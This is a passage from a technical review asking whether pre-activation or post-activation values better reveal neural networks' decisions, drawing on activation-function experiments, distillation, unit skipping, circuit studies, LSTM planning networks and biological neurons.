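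In Kong and colleagues' data, the unusual shape of the Wasserstein neurons' distributions lies mostly below zero in Pythia 1.4B. In OPT 1.3B, a language model with ReLU, it lies above zero, where the values can reach later layers. The two models differ in other ways too, but networks may well put distinctions between inputs wherever the activation function can pass them to later layers.

The direct test is to train or retrain a model with a different activation function. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) trained versions of OPT 1.3B from scratch on 100 billion tokens with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, and found very similar performance. They also replaced the activation functions of the already trained Falcon 7B and Llama 7B with ReLU and trained both models on another 30 billion tokens. After this training, average accuracy on nine tests was down from 66.8% to 65.2%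 for Falcon and from 68.4% to 67.1% for Llama.

Kong and colleagues suggest that the lost negative range may explain why such conversions don't fully recover. Mirzadeh and colleagues point instead to the short retraining, which for Llama was about 3% of the original training. Both could be right, since a model that relies on negative values would need time to learn another way to do what those values did.

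Later comparisons mostly indicate that models can do without negative gate outputs, but they differ on how much performance is lost. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) reports that gated models with ReLU performed comparably to SwiGLU models of the same size. *Turbo Sparse* (2024) applied ReLU to both the gate value and the up value, so that a neuron's output is nonzero only when both are positive. After 5 billion training tokens, a 300-million-parameter model with this change had a slightly higher training loss than its SwiGLU counterpart but a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared ReLU and SiLU in models with 1.5 billion parameters and also describes the advantage of smooth functions as minor.

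In the most informative experiment, from *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) varied the negative and positive ranges of the activation function separately. They trained gated models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and measured each model's loss on new text.

| Gate output below zero | Gate output above zero | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU(g) | SiLU(g) | 2.122 | 1.974 |
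| SiLU(g) | g | 2.124 | 1.980 |
| 0 | SiLU(g) | 2.151 | 2.033 |
| 0 | g | 2.161 | 2.043 |

Straightening the positive half made almost no difference, which matches what Kong and colleagues found in trained models. Training without the negative half raised perplexity by about 3% in the smaller model and 6% in the larger one. These increases are real but much smaller than the doubling that Kong and colleagues caused by clamping 2% of the neurons in a finished model.

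Even this drop in performance may not mean that the finished model needs negative outputs. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative gate values, so a neuron learns nothing from the tokens that produce them. To separate this training problem from the effect of removing negative outputs, Lomeli and colleagues trained models that applied SiLU to negative gate values a random 30% of the time and ReLU otherwise, and always left positive values unchanged. When they switched to ReLU alone after training, the loss rose from 2.146 to 2.363 in the smaller model and from 2.006 to 2.257 in the larger. When they instead used ReLU alone for the last 5% of training, the loss ended at 2.141 and 1.998, respectively.

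These final models have no negative gate outputs, yet they closed about half of ReLU's gap to SiLU in the smaller size and about two thirds in the larger. Much of ReLU's disadvantage therefore seems to come from how it trains. The jump after an abrupt switch shows that these models still depended on the remaining negative values, even though they had used ReLU for most negative values throughout training. Models trained only with SiLU until a switch to ReLU for the last 5% of training did no better than models that used ReLU from the start. The learning rate is very low by then, so longer retraining or a higher learning rate might have helped.

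A ReLU gate doesn't prevent all negative outputs, because a positive gate value and a negative up value still give a negative product. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 models do prevent them, by using squared ReLU, max(0, z)², in ungated units. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) compares this design with SwiGLU at six model sizes and reports that SwiGLU's training loss was lower by 0.42% at 1 billion parameters and by 0.99% at 30 billion. The designs also differ in gating, so the negative range may account for little of the gap. The gap matters to developers, since Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that a 1% lower loss could be worth a 20% to 25% saving in training. But a capable model with 30 billion parameters can evidently learn grammar without negative post-activations.

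SiLU and ReLU models could still differ on particular kinds of grammar even if their average losses and benchmark scores are similar. Training matched models of each type and testing both on TSE would show whether the ability that Kong and colleagues disrupted takes the same form, or requires the same number of neurons, when the negative range is missing.

### Closing the positive tail

The same contrast between trained models and retrained ones appears at the other end of the range. SiLU's output keeps growing as g increases. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tests a replacement, MemGLU, whose gate output rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero:

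gate output = c · tanh(g) · sech(g)

Here sech(g) is 2/(e^g + e^(−g)), and c is a constant that makes the gate's typical output match SiLU's at the start of training. The output peaks at g ≈ 0.88. In the larger of the two models tested, c was about 0.70, so a gate value of 5 gives an output of only 0.009, while SiLU gives 4.97. Negative gate values give the same outputs with the opposite sign, so the minimum is about −0.35, not far from SiLU's −0.28.

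The experiment used three pairs of training runs at each of two model sizes, 9 million and 30 million parameters. Both models in a pair started from the same weights and trained on the same data in the same order. MemGLU's final loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million.

Suppressing the positive tail in the trained SwiGLU models, without retraining, was far more harmful. Capping the gate output at 0.62, SiLU's value at g = 0.88, raised the loss by 0.03 in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger. Setting the output to zero for every g above 0.88 raised the loss by 0.40 and 0.96, respectively. The 0.96 increase is more than 200 times the difference in loss between training the larger model with SwiGLU and with MemGLU.

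Only 5% of the larger SwiGLU model's gate values were above 0.88, but they accounted for 55% of the total squared size of the gated products. In the MemGLU model, 4% were above 0.88, and they accounted for less than 9% of its total. A gate value of 5 therefore indicates a strong contribution in the SwiGLU model and almost none in the MemGLU model, although the two models predict text about equally well. The gate's output is also a poorer guide to the gate value in MemGLU, because gate values of 0.5 and 1.41 give the same output, whereas SiLU gives a different output for each positive gate value.

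These models are very small, and the harm from suppressing the tail grew with model size, so a larger model might have more trouble learning without the tail. *PowLU* (2026) provides some evidence from language-model pre-training for a milder change. Its activation function limits growth for large positive inputs without forcing the output back to zero, and it achieved results competitive with SwiGLU.

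## Methods that had to choose one quantity

Some methods need a single number from each unit. Training a small network to copy a large one requires choosing which internal values to copy, and speeding up a model by skipping units requires a rule for which units to skip. How well these methods work is indirect evidence about which quantity matters, especially when the same study also tried an alternative.

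### Copying a network before or after ReLU

In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns from a trained "teacher" by copying its outputs, its hidden values or both. One early method of copying hidden values penalised the squared difference between the teacher's and the student's post-activations.

*Knowledge Transfer via Distillation of Activation Boundaries Formed by Hidden Neurons* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) argues that this penalty mostly copies strong responses and neglects the point at which each unit switches on. For a ReLU unit, that point is z = 0, and the inputs that produce it form a flat surface called the activation boundary. The sign of z shows which side of the boundary an input is on, and the unit is active only on the positive side. As long as the input crosses no unit's boundary, a ReLU network is a linear function of that input. Any bend in the border between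 "choose A" and "choose B" must therefore lie on some unit's activation boundary.

However, the signs alone don't determine the decision. The two units in the earlier probing example have sums x − 0.5 and −x − 0.5. If the network picks A when their ReLU outputs add up to more than 0.1, and B otherwise, it picks B at x = 0.55 and A at x = 0.7, even though the first unit is on and the second is off in both cases.

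Heo and colleagues copy the signs by penalizing the student's pre-activation s. The penalty is max(0, μ − s)² if the teacher's unit is on and max(0, μ + s)² if it is off, where the margin μ is usually 1.

| Teacher's sum | Student's sum | Squared difference after ReLU | Boundary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| 3 | −3 | 9 | 16 |

The last row shows another problem with copying after ReLU. The squared difference is large, but ReLU is flat at −3, so a small change in the student's sum doesn't reduce the difference and the unit learns nothing from this example. The boundary penalty still pushes the sum upwards.

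In a test on the image dataset CIFAR-10, where teacher and student had the same architecture, the student trained with the boundary penalty had 93% to 96% of its units in the same on-off state as the teacher's. With the squared difference, the match was 56% to 67%, where chance is 50%. Classification error was 5.1% with the boundary penalty and 10.1% with the squared difference.

This result is weaker evidence for pre-activations than it looks, because the two penalties differ in shape as well as in where they apply. The on-off state is also just as visible after ReLU, since ReLU(z) is positive exactly when z is. The pre-activation adds a way to correct a student's unit that is wrongly off, which helps with training but is little evidence of where the teacher's decision is easiest to read. The advantage over other distillation methods also shrank with more training. After two passes through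 the data, the error was 16.4%, against 37.7% for the next-best method, but after 120 passes it was 5.58% against 5.77%.

Heo and colleagues also varied which layers they copied and the size of the margin, using a tenth of the training data. Copying a single layer gave errors between 15.4% and 19.1%, and copying all three gave 13.1%. Raising the margin from 0.75 to 4 lowered the error from 13.9% to 11.7%. Neither test compares applying the same penalty before ReLU with applying it after.

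A second method, from *A Comprehensive Overhaul of Feature Distillation* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2019), also copies the size of positive values. It takes the teacher's values before ReLU and replaces each value z with max(z, m), where m is the average of the negative values in that channel (a group of units that share weights across the image). If this target is zero or less, the student receives no penalty for any value at or below it. If m = −0.8, a teacher's value of −3 becomes a target of −0.8. A student's value of −2 then receives no penalty, and a value of −0.3 receives a penalty of 0.25.

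So the method uses pre-activations but ignores most of what distinguishes them from post-activations. Heo and colleagues call the negative values "adverse" information because the teacher's later layers never receive them. A 50-layer student trained this way reached 21.65% error on the ImageNet photographs, just below its 152-layer teacher's 21.69%. They attribute a significant improvement to taking the values before ReLU, but the 21.65% result also reflects the new target, the one-sided penalty and a change in how the teacher normalises its values.

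Clamping experiments by Kong and colleagues showed that later layers in networks with GELU or SwiGLU use mildly negative values, so the argument doesn't apply to those networks. A student that could ignore the teacher's negative values might fail to learn something the teacher uses.

More recent distillation work has focused more on which layer to copy. *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) copies the features just before the final classifier, and passes the student's version through a small learned layer that ends in ReLU. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) found that copying the inputs to the last layer worked better than copying the inputs to the layer before it. However, *Distillation Dynamics* (2025) found that copying late layers hurts in vision transformers. After 500 passes through the data, a student that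 copied the last layer's features reached 77.59% accuracy, while one trained only on the teacher's outputs reached 78.07%. These comparisons are between depths, so they don't show which side of a given nonlinearity is better to copy.

### Ranking SwiGLU units by gate, up value or product

A language model that generates one token at a time spends much of its time loading weights from memory, and most of those weights are in MLP blocks. If a unit's gated product h is close to zero, skipping the unit avoids loading its weights and barely changes the block's output. But computing h exactly requires loading the gate and up weights of every unit.

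Methods for skipping units avoid this problem in different ways. CATS (2024) computes all the gate values, drops the units with the smallest |SiLU(g)|, and computes up values only for the rest. COUNTDOWN (2025) computes all the up values and drops the units with the smallest |u|. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates h for every unit from a compressed copy of the gate and up weights, drops the units with the smallest estimates, and computes the rest exactly.

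Liu and colleagues tested CATS, COUNTDOWN and Prox on ten models, nine with SwiGLU and one, Gemma 3 12B, with GEGLU. They matched the methods by the total computation saved, which makes the rankings hard to compare. At "60% sparsity", CATS and COUNTDOWN have to drop 90% of the units, because each computes one of the three matrices in full, while Prox drops only 70%. The table instead groups settings with a similar share of dropped units. Each score is an average over the ten models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

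| Ranking | Units dropped | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71.6 |
| SiLU(g) (CATS) | 60% | 59.2 |
| u (COUNTDOWN) | 60% | 68.6 |
| Estimated h (Prox) | 62% | 71.1 |
| SiLU(g) (CATS) | 75% | 46.4 |
| u (COUNTDOWN) | 75% | 64.8 |
| Estimated h (Prox) | 77% | 65.2 |

The up value u was the better of the two factors for ranking units. It gave higher benchmark scores than SiLU(g) in all 30 comparisons (ten models at three levels of sparsity), although SiLU(g) gave lower perplexity in four of them. The gap in scores varied a lot between models. With 60% of units dropped, Qwen3 1.7B fell from 61.4 to 59.3 when ranked by u and to 35.3 when ranked by SiLU(g), while Llama 3 8B fell from 70.1 to 68.7 with u and to 65.9 with SiLU(g).

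One possible reason is that most gates are closed, and CATS treats a unit with a closed gate as small even if a large up value makes its product large. A unit with g = −1 and u = −3 has a product of 0.81, and one with g = 1 and u = 0.1 has a product of 0.07, but CATS would drop the first before the second. Ranking by u can instead keep a unit with a small product, when a large up value meets a gate value far below zero, but this mistake appears less harmful, judging by the scores.

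The product itself, h, is the best of the three when it is available. In an idealised test, Liu and colleagues ranked units by their exact h, and dropping the lowest-ranked 70% raised perplexity by less than 3% in most models. This is plausible because most products are tiny. Under the sharply peaked distribution that Liu and colleagues use to approximate the products, the largest 30% account for about 88% of the total squared size.

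A rough estimate of h loses much of this advantage. In the last row of the table, Prox estimates h from only 30% of the block's inputs and scores about the same as COUNTDOWN with the exact u. COUNTDOWN also has a version that trains small predictors to pick units by h, but Liu and colleagues used the version based on u because it scored higher. The choice between u and h therefore depends partly on how accurately each can be obtained and how much computation that takes.

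Estimates accurate enough to rank units may still be too inaccurate to use as the units' outputs. When Liu and colleagues passed the estimated products to later layers instead of recomputing the selected ones exactly, Qwen3 8B's score at the highest sparsity fell from 68.6 to 44.3.

How much a model seems to lose when units are dropped also depends on the kind of decision tested. When Prox dropped 70% of Gemma 3 12B's units, the model's average benchmark score fell only from 77.9 to 77.5, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.4 to 946. In most of the benchmarks, the model chooses among a few given answers. It evidently still chose mostly correctly, even though it now predicted the next token in ordinary text very poorly.

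### Circuits of neurons for subject-verb agreement

Research on circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour, comes closer to measuring a decision. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "like" over "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They measured this choice by the difference between the two forms' logits.

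They estimated how much each neuron contributes to this difference and kept the highest-scoring ones. To test the resulting circuit, they set every other neuron to its average value and checked that the logit difference remained. They also set the circuit's neurons to their averages and checked that it disappeared. A circuit of around 100 neurons was enough to control the choice, and with the better of two scoring methods, about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. A neuron counts separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

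They scored the gated product h. Circuits built from h were about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLP block's output, W_out · h. The reduction was similar in Gemma 2 2B.

This comparison shows that the choice of coordinates matters. It doesn't test pre-activations against post-activations, because both h and the block's output come after the nonlinearity. A single neuron's contribution is one entry of h, but its output weights spread that contribution over all 4,096 entries of the block's output, so a circuit needs many of those entries to capture what one neuron does. Arora and colleagues attribute the gap to the nonlinearity. Gurnee and colleagues gave the same explanation when they found that single neurons outperformed random mixtures of neurons.

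They did not include g or u in the comparison, and their scoring methods would have had trouble telling some of the candidates apart. Their first method, integrated gradients, gives a value v the score

(v − v′) ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂v) dα = m(v) − m(v′)

Here m is the logit difference, v′ is the value on a matching sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, and α sets how far the value has moved from v′ to v when the slope is measured. The integral equals the change in m from replacing v′ with v. In a plain GELU unit, swapping in another sentence's pre-activation has the same effect as swapping in the corresponding post-activation, so the two would get the same score, apart from numerical error.

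The better method, RelP, replaces each nonlinearity with a multiplication by a constant. It treats SiLU(g) as c · g, where c is σ(g) at the current input, so that h = c · g · u. When there is no matching sentence to compare with, the score of a value v is v · ∂m/∂v. RelP also halves the gradient that passes through the product of g and u, because it would otherwise count the neuron's contribution twice. The score of the gate value is then

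g · ½ · c · u · ∂m/∂h = ½ · h · ∂m/∂h

This is half the score of h, and the same calculation for u gives the other half. All three quantities would rank the neurons in the same order, so the small circuits found with h aren't evidence against using g or u. The later ablation could still give different results, because setting g and u to their averages doesn't generally produce the average of h.

Arora and colleagues also changed h directly. They asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most questions by scaling h for a single neuron in layer 23. This is good evidence that the model uses h to produce its answer, though scaling g or u might have worked too.

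In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to the post-activations of Pythia 1B, which has plain GELU units. They found that 18 neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) carry most of the agreement signal. Earlier in training, when accuracy was already high, it took 42 neurons at the subject alone to control the choice at least halfway.

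These small circuits may be compatible with the damage that Kong and colleagues caused by clamping the negative gate values of 1% of Llama's neurons. That 1% is several thousand neurons, and the agreement circuit's neurons could be among them or depend on them. Recording the signs of g and u in that circuit would help to settle this.

### Why compression and imitation are weak evidence

A method that skips units has to preserve the block's output, so it keeps the units with large values, but predicting a decision requires values that differ between the options. Suppose one unit has a product of 10 whatever the model chooses, and another has 0.1 when it chooses A and −0.1 when it chooses B. Ranking by size keeps the first unit, which may well be essential to the model, and drops the second, although only the second predicts the choice.

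Average benchmark scores can also hide changed decisions. If dropping units turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the score stays the same although ten decisions have changed.

A student can learn to make good decisions by imitating a teacher without acquiring the teacher's internal values. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared students and teachers with identical architectures and found that learning from a teacher didn't necessarily make the student's features resemble the teacher's, even when both started from the same weights. Copying hidden values directly doesn't guarantee a resemblance either. In *Normalized Feature Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (2022), direct copying brought the average size of the student's responses close to the teacher's, but the overall similarity of their features remained low. A quantity that is useful to copy may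 simply give the student a better training signal, as with the boundary penalty for units that are wrongly off.

A compression study could provide more evidence about decisions by dropping the same number of units under each ranking and counting how often the model's top answer changes. That would still only show which units the model depends on. To find out whether g, u or h best predicts the answer, a researcher would have to train probes on all three.

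## Recurrent networks and biological neurons

A feedforward unit's pre-activation can affect later computation only through the unit's output. A recurrent network processes its input in steps, such as one word or one game position at a time, and reuses values from earlier steps. If a recurrent unit keeps an internal sum from one step to the next, that sum can change a later output without affecting the current one.

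### Cell state and output in an LSTM

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent design built around such a sum. Each unit has a cell state c, which it carries forward, and an output h, which other units receive:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · n_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here n_t is new content, between −1 and 1. The forget gate f, input gate i and output gate o, which usually lie between 0 and 1, set how much of the old cell state the unit keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it outputs. The unit computes each of these four values by applying a sigmoid or tanh to a weighted sum of the current input and the previous outputs h_{t−1}.

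In the table, the unit receives no new content at the second step, and its output gate is then fully open.

| Cell state now | Output gate now | Output now | Forget gate at next step | Output at next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.96 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.2 | 0.83 |

The first two cell states give the same output now and opposite outputs one step later. The last two give almost the same output because tanh is nearly flat above 3, but their outputs differ more clearly when the forget gate shrinks both states.

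The LSTM's pre-activations are the four weighted sums that go through nonlinearities to produce n, f, i and o. The cell state resembles a pre-activation because it has no fixed upper limit and passes through tanh on its way to the output, but it is a running total of products whose factors have already gone through nonlinearities.

The output h also depends on the output gate, so the cell state c alone doesn't determine it. If c is 2 in two cases and the output gate is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, h is 0 in the first and 0.96 in the second. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't establish whether c or h contains more information about a decision, and each can contain information that the other lacks.

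### Storing whether a subject is plural

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes how one trained model used this storage to match verbs to their subjects. Two of the model's units stored whether the subject was singular or plural. A third unit tracked sentence structure and, between the subject and the verb, pushed the first two units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. After seven words, a forget gate of 0.99 leaves 93% of the stored value, while one of 0.8 leaves only 21%.

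*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) compared c and h in a two-layer LSTM by training separate probes on each to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural. For sentences on which the model favoured the right verb form, the upper layer's probes were 91% accurate on c and 90% on h, averaged over the words of the sentence. The test sets had roughly 100 sentences or fewer, so the one-point difference means little. Probes on the gates reached 86% or 87%.

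When the model favoured the wrong form, accuracy fell to 65% on c and 62% on h. Because there are only two forms, the probes matched the model's choice 35% and 38% of the time. On average, they decoded the correct grammatical number rather than the model's decision.

Accuracy changes partway through the sentence, which that average does not show. Giulianelli and colleagues also trained probes on c at each word position and tested them on sentences with a misleading noun, such as a plural noun between a singular subject and its verb. When the model went on to choose the wrong form, the probes' accuracy after that noun fell below 50%. Since there are only two forms, the probes' answers then matched the model's eventual choice more than half the time, although Giulianelli and colleagues took the low accuracy to mean that the state no longer contained information about number.

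They then used probes for both c and h to adjust the model's states after the subject, which greatly improved its choice of verbs. This shows that the model used those states, but not whether c or h mattered more, because they adjusted both.

### Planned moves in Sokoban

Networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban allow a closer test, because the network's own later moves can serve as the probe's labels. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid but cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

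Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It has three LSTM layers, which run three times before every move. Each layer has 32 cell-state values and 32 outputs for each square of the grid. The part that scores the possible moves takes the last layer's outputs h as input, so the cell state can affect the next move only through h.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the cell state. One probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, or that the player would never do so again. Its input was only the 32 values at that square. In the second layer, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect probe, averaged 0.93 over the five possible answers. The same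 kind of probe scored about 0.25 on the raw game position, or 0.52 when its input included the neighbouring squares, so the network had evidently computed most of the information that the cell-state probe used.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by building levels with a short and a long route and adding the probes' weight vectors to the cell state, c, to favour the long one. The edit worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, when the routes were for the player, and in 56% to 81% when they were for a box. Random vectors of similar size worked in 4% to 34%. Later computation therefore depends on c, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the hidden state, h, because editing c also changes h.

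In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave their probes both c and h as input. A probe for box pushes correctly predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan from h without training a probe. Many of the 32 outputs per square, called channels, stand for a direction. If the "right" channel is high at a square, a box that reaches that square will probably go right.

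| Study | Values read | F1, box pushes | Successful edits, box pushes | Successful edits, player moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | c | 0.93 (second layer) | 56–81% | 90–99% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | c and h together | 0.86 | 49%, or 83% in the best case | 7%, or 21% in the best case |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | single channels of h | not scored by F1 | 86% | 53% |

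The rows can't be used to rank c against h because the experiments differed. Bush and colleagues trained their own network and edited whole routes in levels designed for the purpose. The 2024 study edited one square at a time in difficult standard levels. Its "best case" counts an edit as successful if it can produce any alternative move that doesn't obviously ruin the level, which is close to how the 2025 study scored its edits.

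The last two rows are easier to compare because they concern the same network. The 2024 probe predicted the player's moves fairly well, with an F1 of 0.72, but editing the state along the probe's weights rarely changed those moves. Editing the channels worked more than twice as often. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

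The 2025 study also compared c and h by ablation. Replacing the cell state carried over from the previous move with its average, in all three layers, lowered performance by 21%. Doing the same to h left the network unable to solve any level. Evidently, the network can recover most of the information it needs from its previous outputs, which enter the weighted sums for every gate. Fixing the forget gate at its average lowered performance by less than 3%.

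An LSTM's cell state can hold information that its output, h, lacks, but this network seems to keep most of its plan in the output. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because h also carries signals between layers, so replacing it disrupts much more than memory. Guez and colleagues' original tests also give weak evidence that the plan is mostly in the output, since a simpler gated memory with half as many parameters did almost as well as the LSTM.

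Negative outputs matter here too. When a planned path runs into a wall, the channel becomes negative at that square, and the negative value spreads back along the path and erases it. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the negative values near a wall with positive ones of the same size. The network then kept a route through the wall.

The network's current move can reveal very little about its plan. For example, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. The 2024 study found that the plan was worse than usual when such a circle began (an F1 of 0.51, against 0.68 at comparable moments) and then improved faster than usual. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles, so most of them seem to provide extra computing time, during which the internal state changes in ways that the moves don't show.

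### Membrane potential and spikes

A biological neuron also sums its inputs over time. Signals arriving at its synapses raise or lower its membrane potential, the voltage across its outer membrane. If the voltage rises about 20 millivolts above its resting level, the neuron fires a spike, a brief pulse that travels to other neurons. This is why people compare the voltage to a pre-activation and spikes to a post-activation.

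According to *Calcium imaging with genetically encoded indicators in behaving primates*, the standard description of neurons in the primary visual cortex has this form. The voltage follows a weighted sum of the visual input, scaled down at high contrast, and the firing rate follows a power of the voltage:

firing rate = k · max(0, V)^p

Here V is the rise above the resting level, and k and p are constants. If p is 3, a preferred stimulus that raises the neuron's voltage by 10 mV produces eight times the firing rate of a stimulus that raises it by 5 mV. With the same p, if the voltage follows a bell curve with a width of 30 degrees around the preferred orientation of a line, the firing rate follows one with a width of 30/√3, or about 17 degrees.

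In *Transformation of Feature Selectivity From Membrane Potential to Spikes*, Shi, Jin and Cang (2018) recorded from inside neurons in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the mouse midbrain. The neurons' spikes were more selective than their membrane voltage for both orientation and direction of motion, as expected if a neuron spikes only when its voltage crosses a threshold. Sharper tuning doesn't mean that spikes contain more information about the stimulus, because a threshold also discards the differences between weak responses.

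However, it can make a combination of conditions easier to read. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* reports on neurons that respond to both a fly's heading and its turning speed. Their spike-rate response to one clearly depended on the other (p = 0.009). This dependence was not significant in their voltage (p = 0.454), though a real effect could easily go undetected with only six neurons. A threshold can produce this pattern when the voltage simply adds the two signals. If each signal adds 6 mV and spiking starts at 10 mV, the neuron spikes only when both are present. The ReLU outputs in the earlier probing example helped a linear probe for the same reason.

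The relation between voltage and spikes isn't fixed either. In *Visual Experience Regulates the Intrinsic Excitability of Visual Cortical Neurons*, the preferred stimulus raised the average voltage by about 11.2 mV in ordinary mice and 10.1 mV in mice with reduced visual input, a difference that could easily be chance, but the firing rates were 2.15 and 0.95 spikes per second. The voltage also fluctuated less in the mice with reduced input, and their resting voltage and spike threshold had shifted. Seven of that group's 35 neurons fired no spikes in response to the stimuli, compared with one of 128 in ordinary mice. Someone who recorded only spikes would conclude that those seven neurons received no visual signal, even though their voltage might well have responded to the stimuli.

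### Signals recorded during a decision

A neuron's tuning describes how it responds to a stimulus. To study a decision, a researcher needs trials on which the stimulus is the same but the animal's choice differs. In *Target-specific membrane potential dynamics of neocortical projection neurons during goal-directed behavior*, thirsty mice learned to lick a water spout after a one-millisecond flick of a single whisker. Researchers recorded the voltage of neurons in the whisker area of the cortex while the trained mice did this task. The mice licked on 77% of trials with a flick and 17% of trials without one, so the same flick led to a lick on some trials but not others.

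Comparing how well a neuron's voltage and spikes predict a choice favors voltage, for reasons that have little to do with which signal the brain uses. In *Membrane potential dynamics of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in mouse barrel cortex*, Kiritani, Pala and colleagues (2023) found that in awake mice, excitatory neurons near the surface of the cortex have voltages well below the firing threshold and rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on 20% of trials with a lick and 10% of trials without one, and the two kinds of trial are equally common. Its spikes predict the choice with only 55% accuracy. Its voltage may do much better because it gives a graded value on every trial. But other neurons receive spikes from many cells at once. Counting the spikes of 100 such neurons would predict the choice with about 92% accuracy if they fired independently. Real neurons share some of their variability,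 so the gain would be smaller.

The mice took about 317 milliseconds to lick, long enough for other brain areas to send signals back, so a late rise in voltage before a lick could be a cause of the decision or a consequence of it. *Projection-specific Activity of Layer 2/3 Neurons* cites earlier work reporting that activity in the whisker area both correlates with performance and contributes causally to it. That supports a role for the area, but it doesn't show that voltage is a better indicator than spikes.

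Recordings of enough neurons can also show when an animal decides. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) describes simultaneous recordings of hundreds of neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum of rats that were weighing a series of sounds. The sounds mostly drove the neurons' joint activity at first, but the neurons' own dynamics mostly drove it later. The researchers proposed that the rat commits to a choice when this switch happens, and they estimated the time of the switch on each trial.

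They tested this against behaviour and found that only sounds before the switch affected the choice, as expected if the estimate is right. The time of the switch varied widely and wasn't tied to the start of the sounds or to the rat's response, so a fixed delay can't explain the result. The spiking of many neurons was thus enough to estimate when the choice became settled, without measuring voltage. Voltage recordings might have given an equally good or better estimate. *In Vivo Whole-Cell Patch-Clamp Methods* lists such recordings from frontal areas of awake rodents, but the method generally reaches only one or a few cells at a time.

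### Where the synaptic analogy fails

A pre-activation in a feedforward network depends only on the current input, while a neuron's voltage also depends on its recent history. Two histories with similar output can leave the neuron at different voltages. Descalzo, Gallego and Sanchez-Vives (2014), in *Adaptation in the Visual Cortex*, injected either constant current or waves of current into neurons in brain slices for 20 seconds, at levels that produced similar numbers of spikes. After the waves, the voltage dropped by an average of 8.5 mV and took about 33 seconds to recover. The drop after constant current was significantly smaller and shorter.

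Such a drop makes the neuron harder to excite, so it can affect much later spikes. In this respect, a neuron is more like an LSTM unit than a GELU unit. However, the two outputs matched only in spike count. Waves of current presumably bunch the spikes together, and other neurons could respond to that timing.

A trained network computes the same values every time it receives the same input, apart from small rounding differences, but neurons in the visual cortex vary from trial to trial. According to *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, the variance of their responses is roughly proportional to the mean, and close to what a Poisson process would give. In a Poisson process, a neuron that averages four spikes has a standard deviation of two. The power law can turn small fluctuations in voltage into large ones in firing rate. With p = 3, a rise of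 6 mV instead of 5 mV increases the rate by 73%. *The Effects of Short-Term Synaptic Depression at Thalamocortical Synapses on Orientation Tuning* therefore estimates firing rates from both the average voltage and its spread across trials. Because of this variability, which a GELU unit doesn't have, the spikes from one trial can be a poor guide to the input.

Spikes are also all-or-nothing, while a post-activation is a graded number. A voltage below threshold, like a negative sum in a ReLU unit, produces no output at that moment. But the voltage still affects how much more input the neuron needs before it fires, whereas the negative sum has no later effect.

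The analogy is weakest for gated units. A SwiGLU unit multiplies two separately weighted sums, but the standard description of a visual neuron has only one voltage to compare with them. That description does include a multiplication, since high contrast scales the response down, but the scaling factor is always positive, so it can't reverse the sign of the response as a negative gate value does. Unlike most LSTMs, the Sokoban networks have an output gate that can be negative, because it uses tanh and ranges from −1 to 1. With an output gate of −0.8 and a tanh(c) of −0.5, the output is +0.4, so a positive output can come from either a positive or a negative stored sum c.
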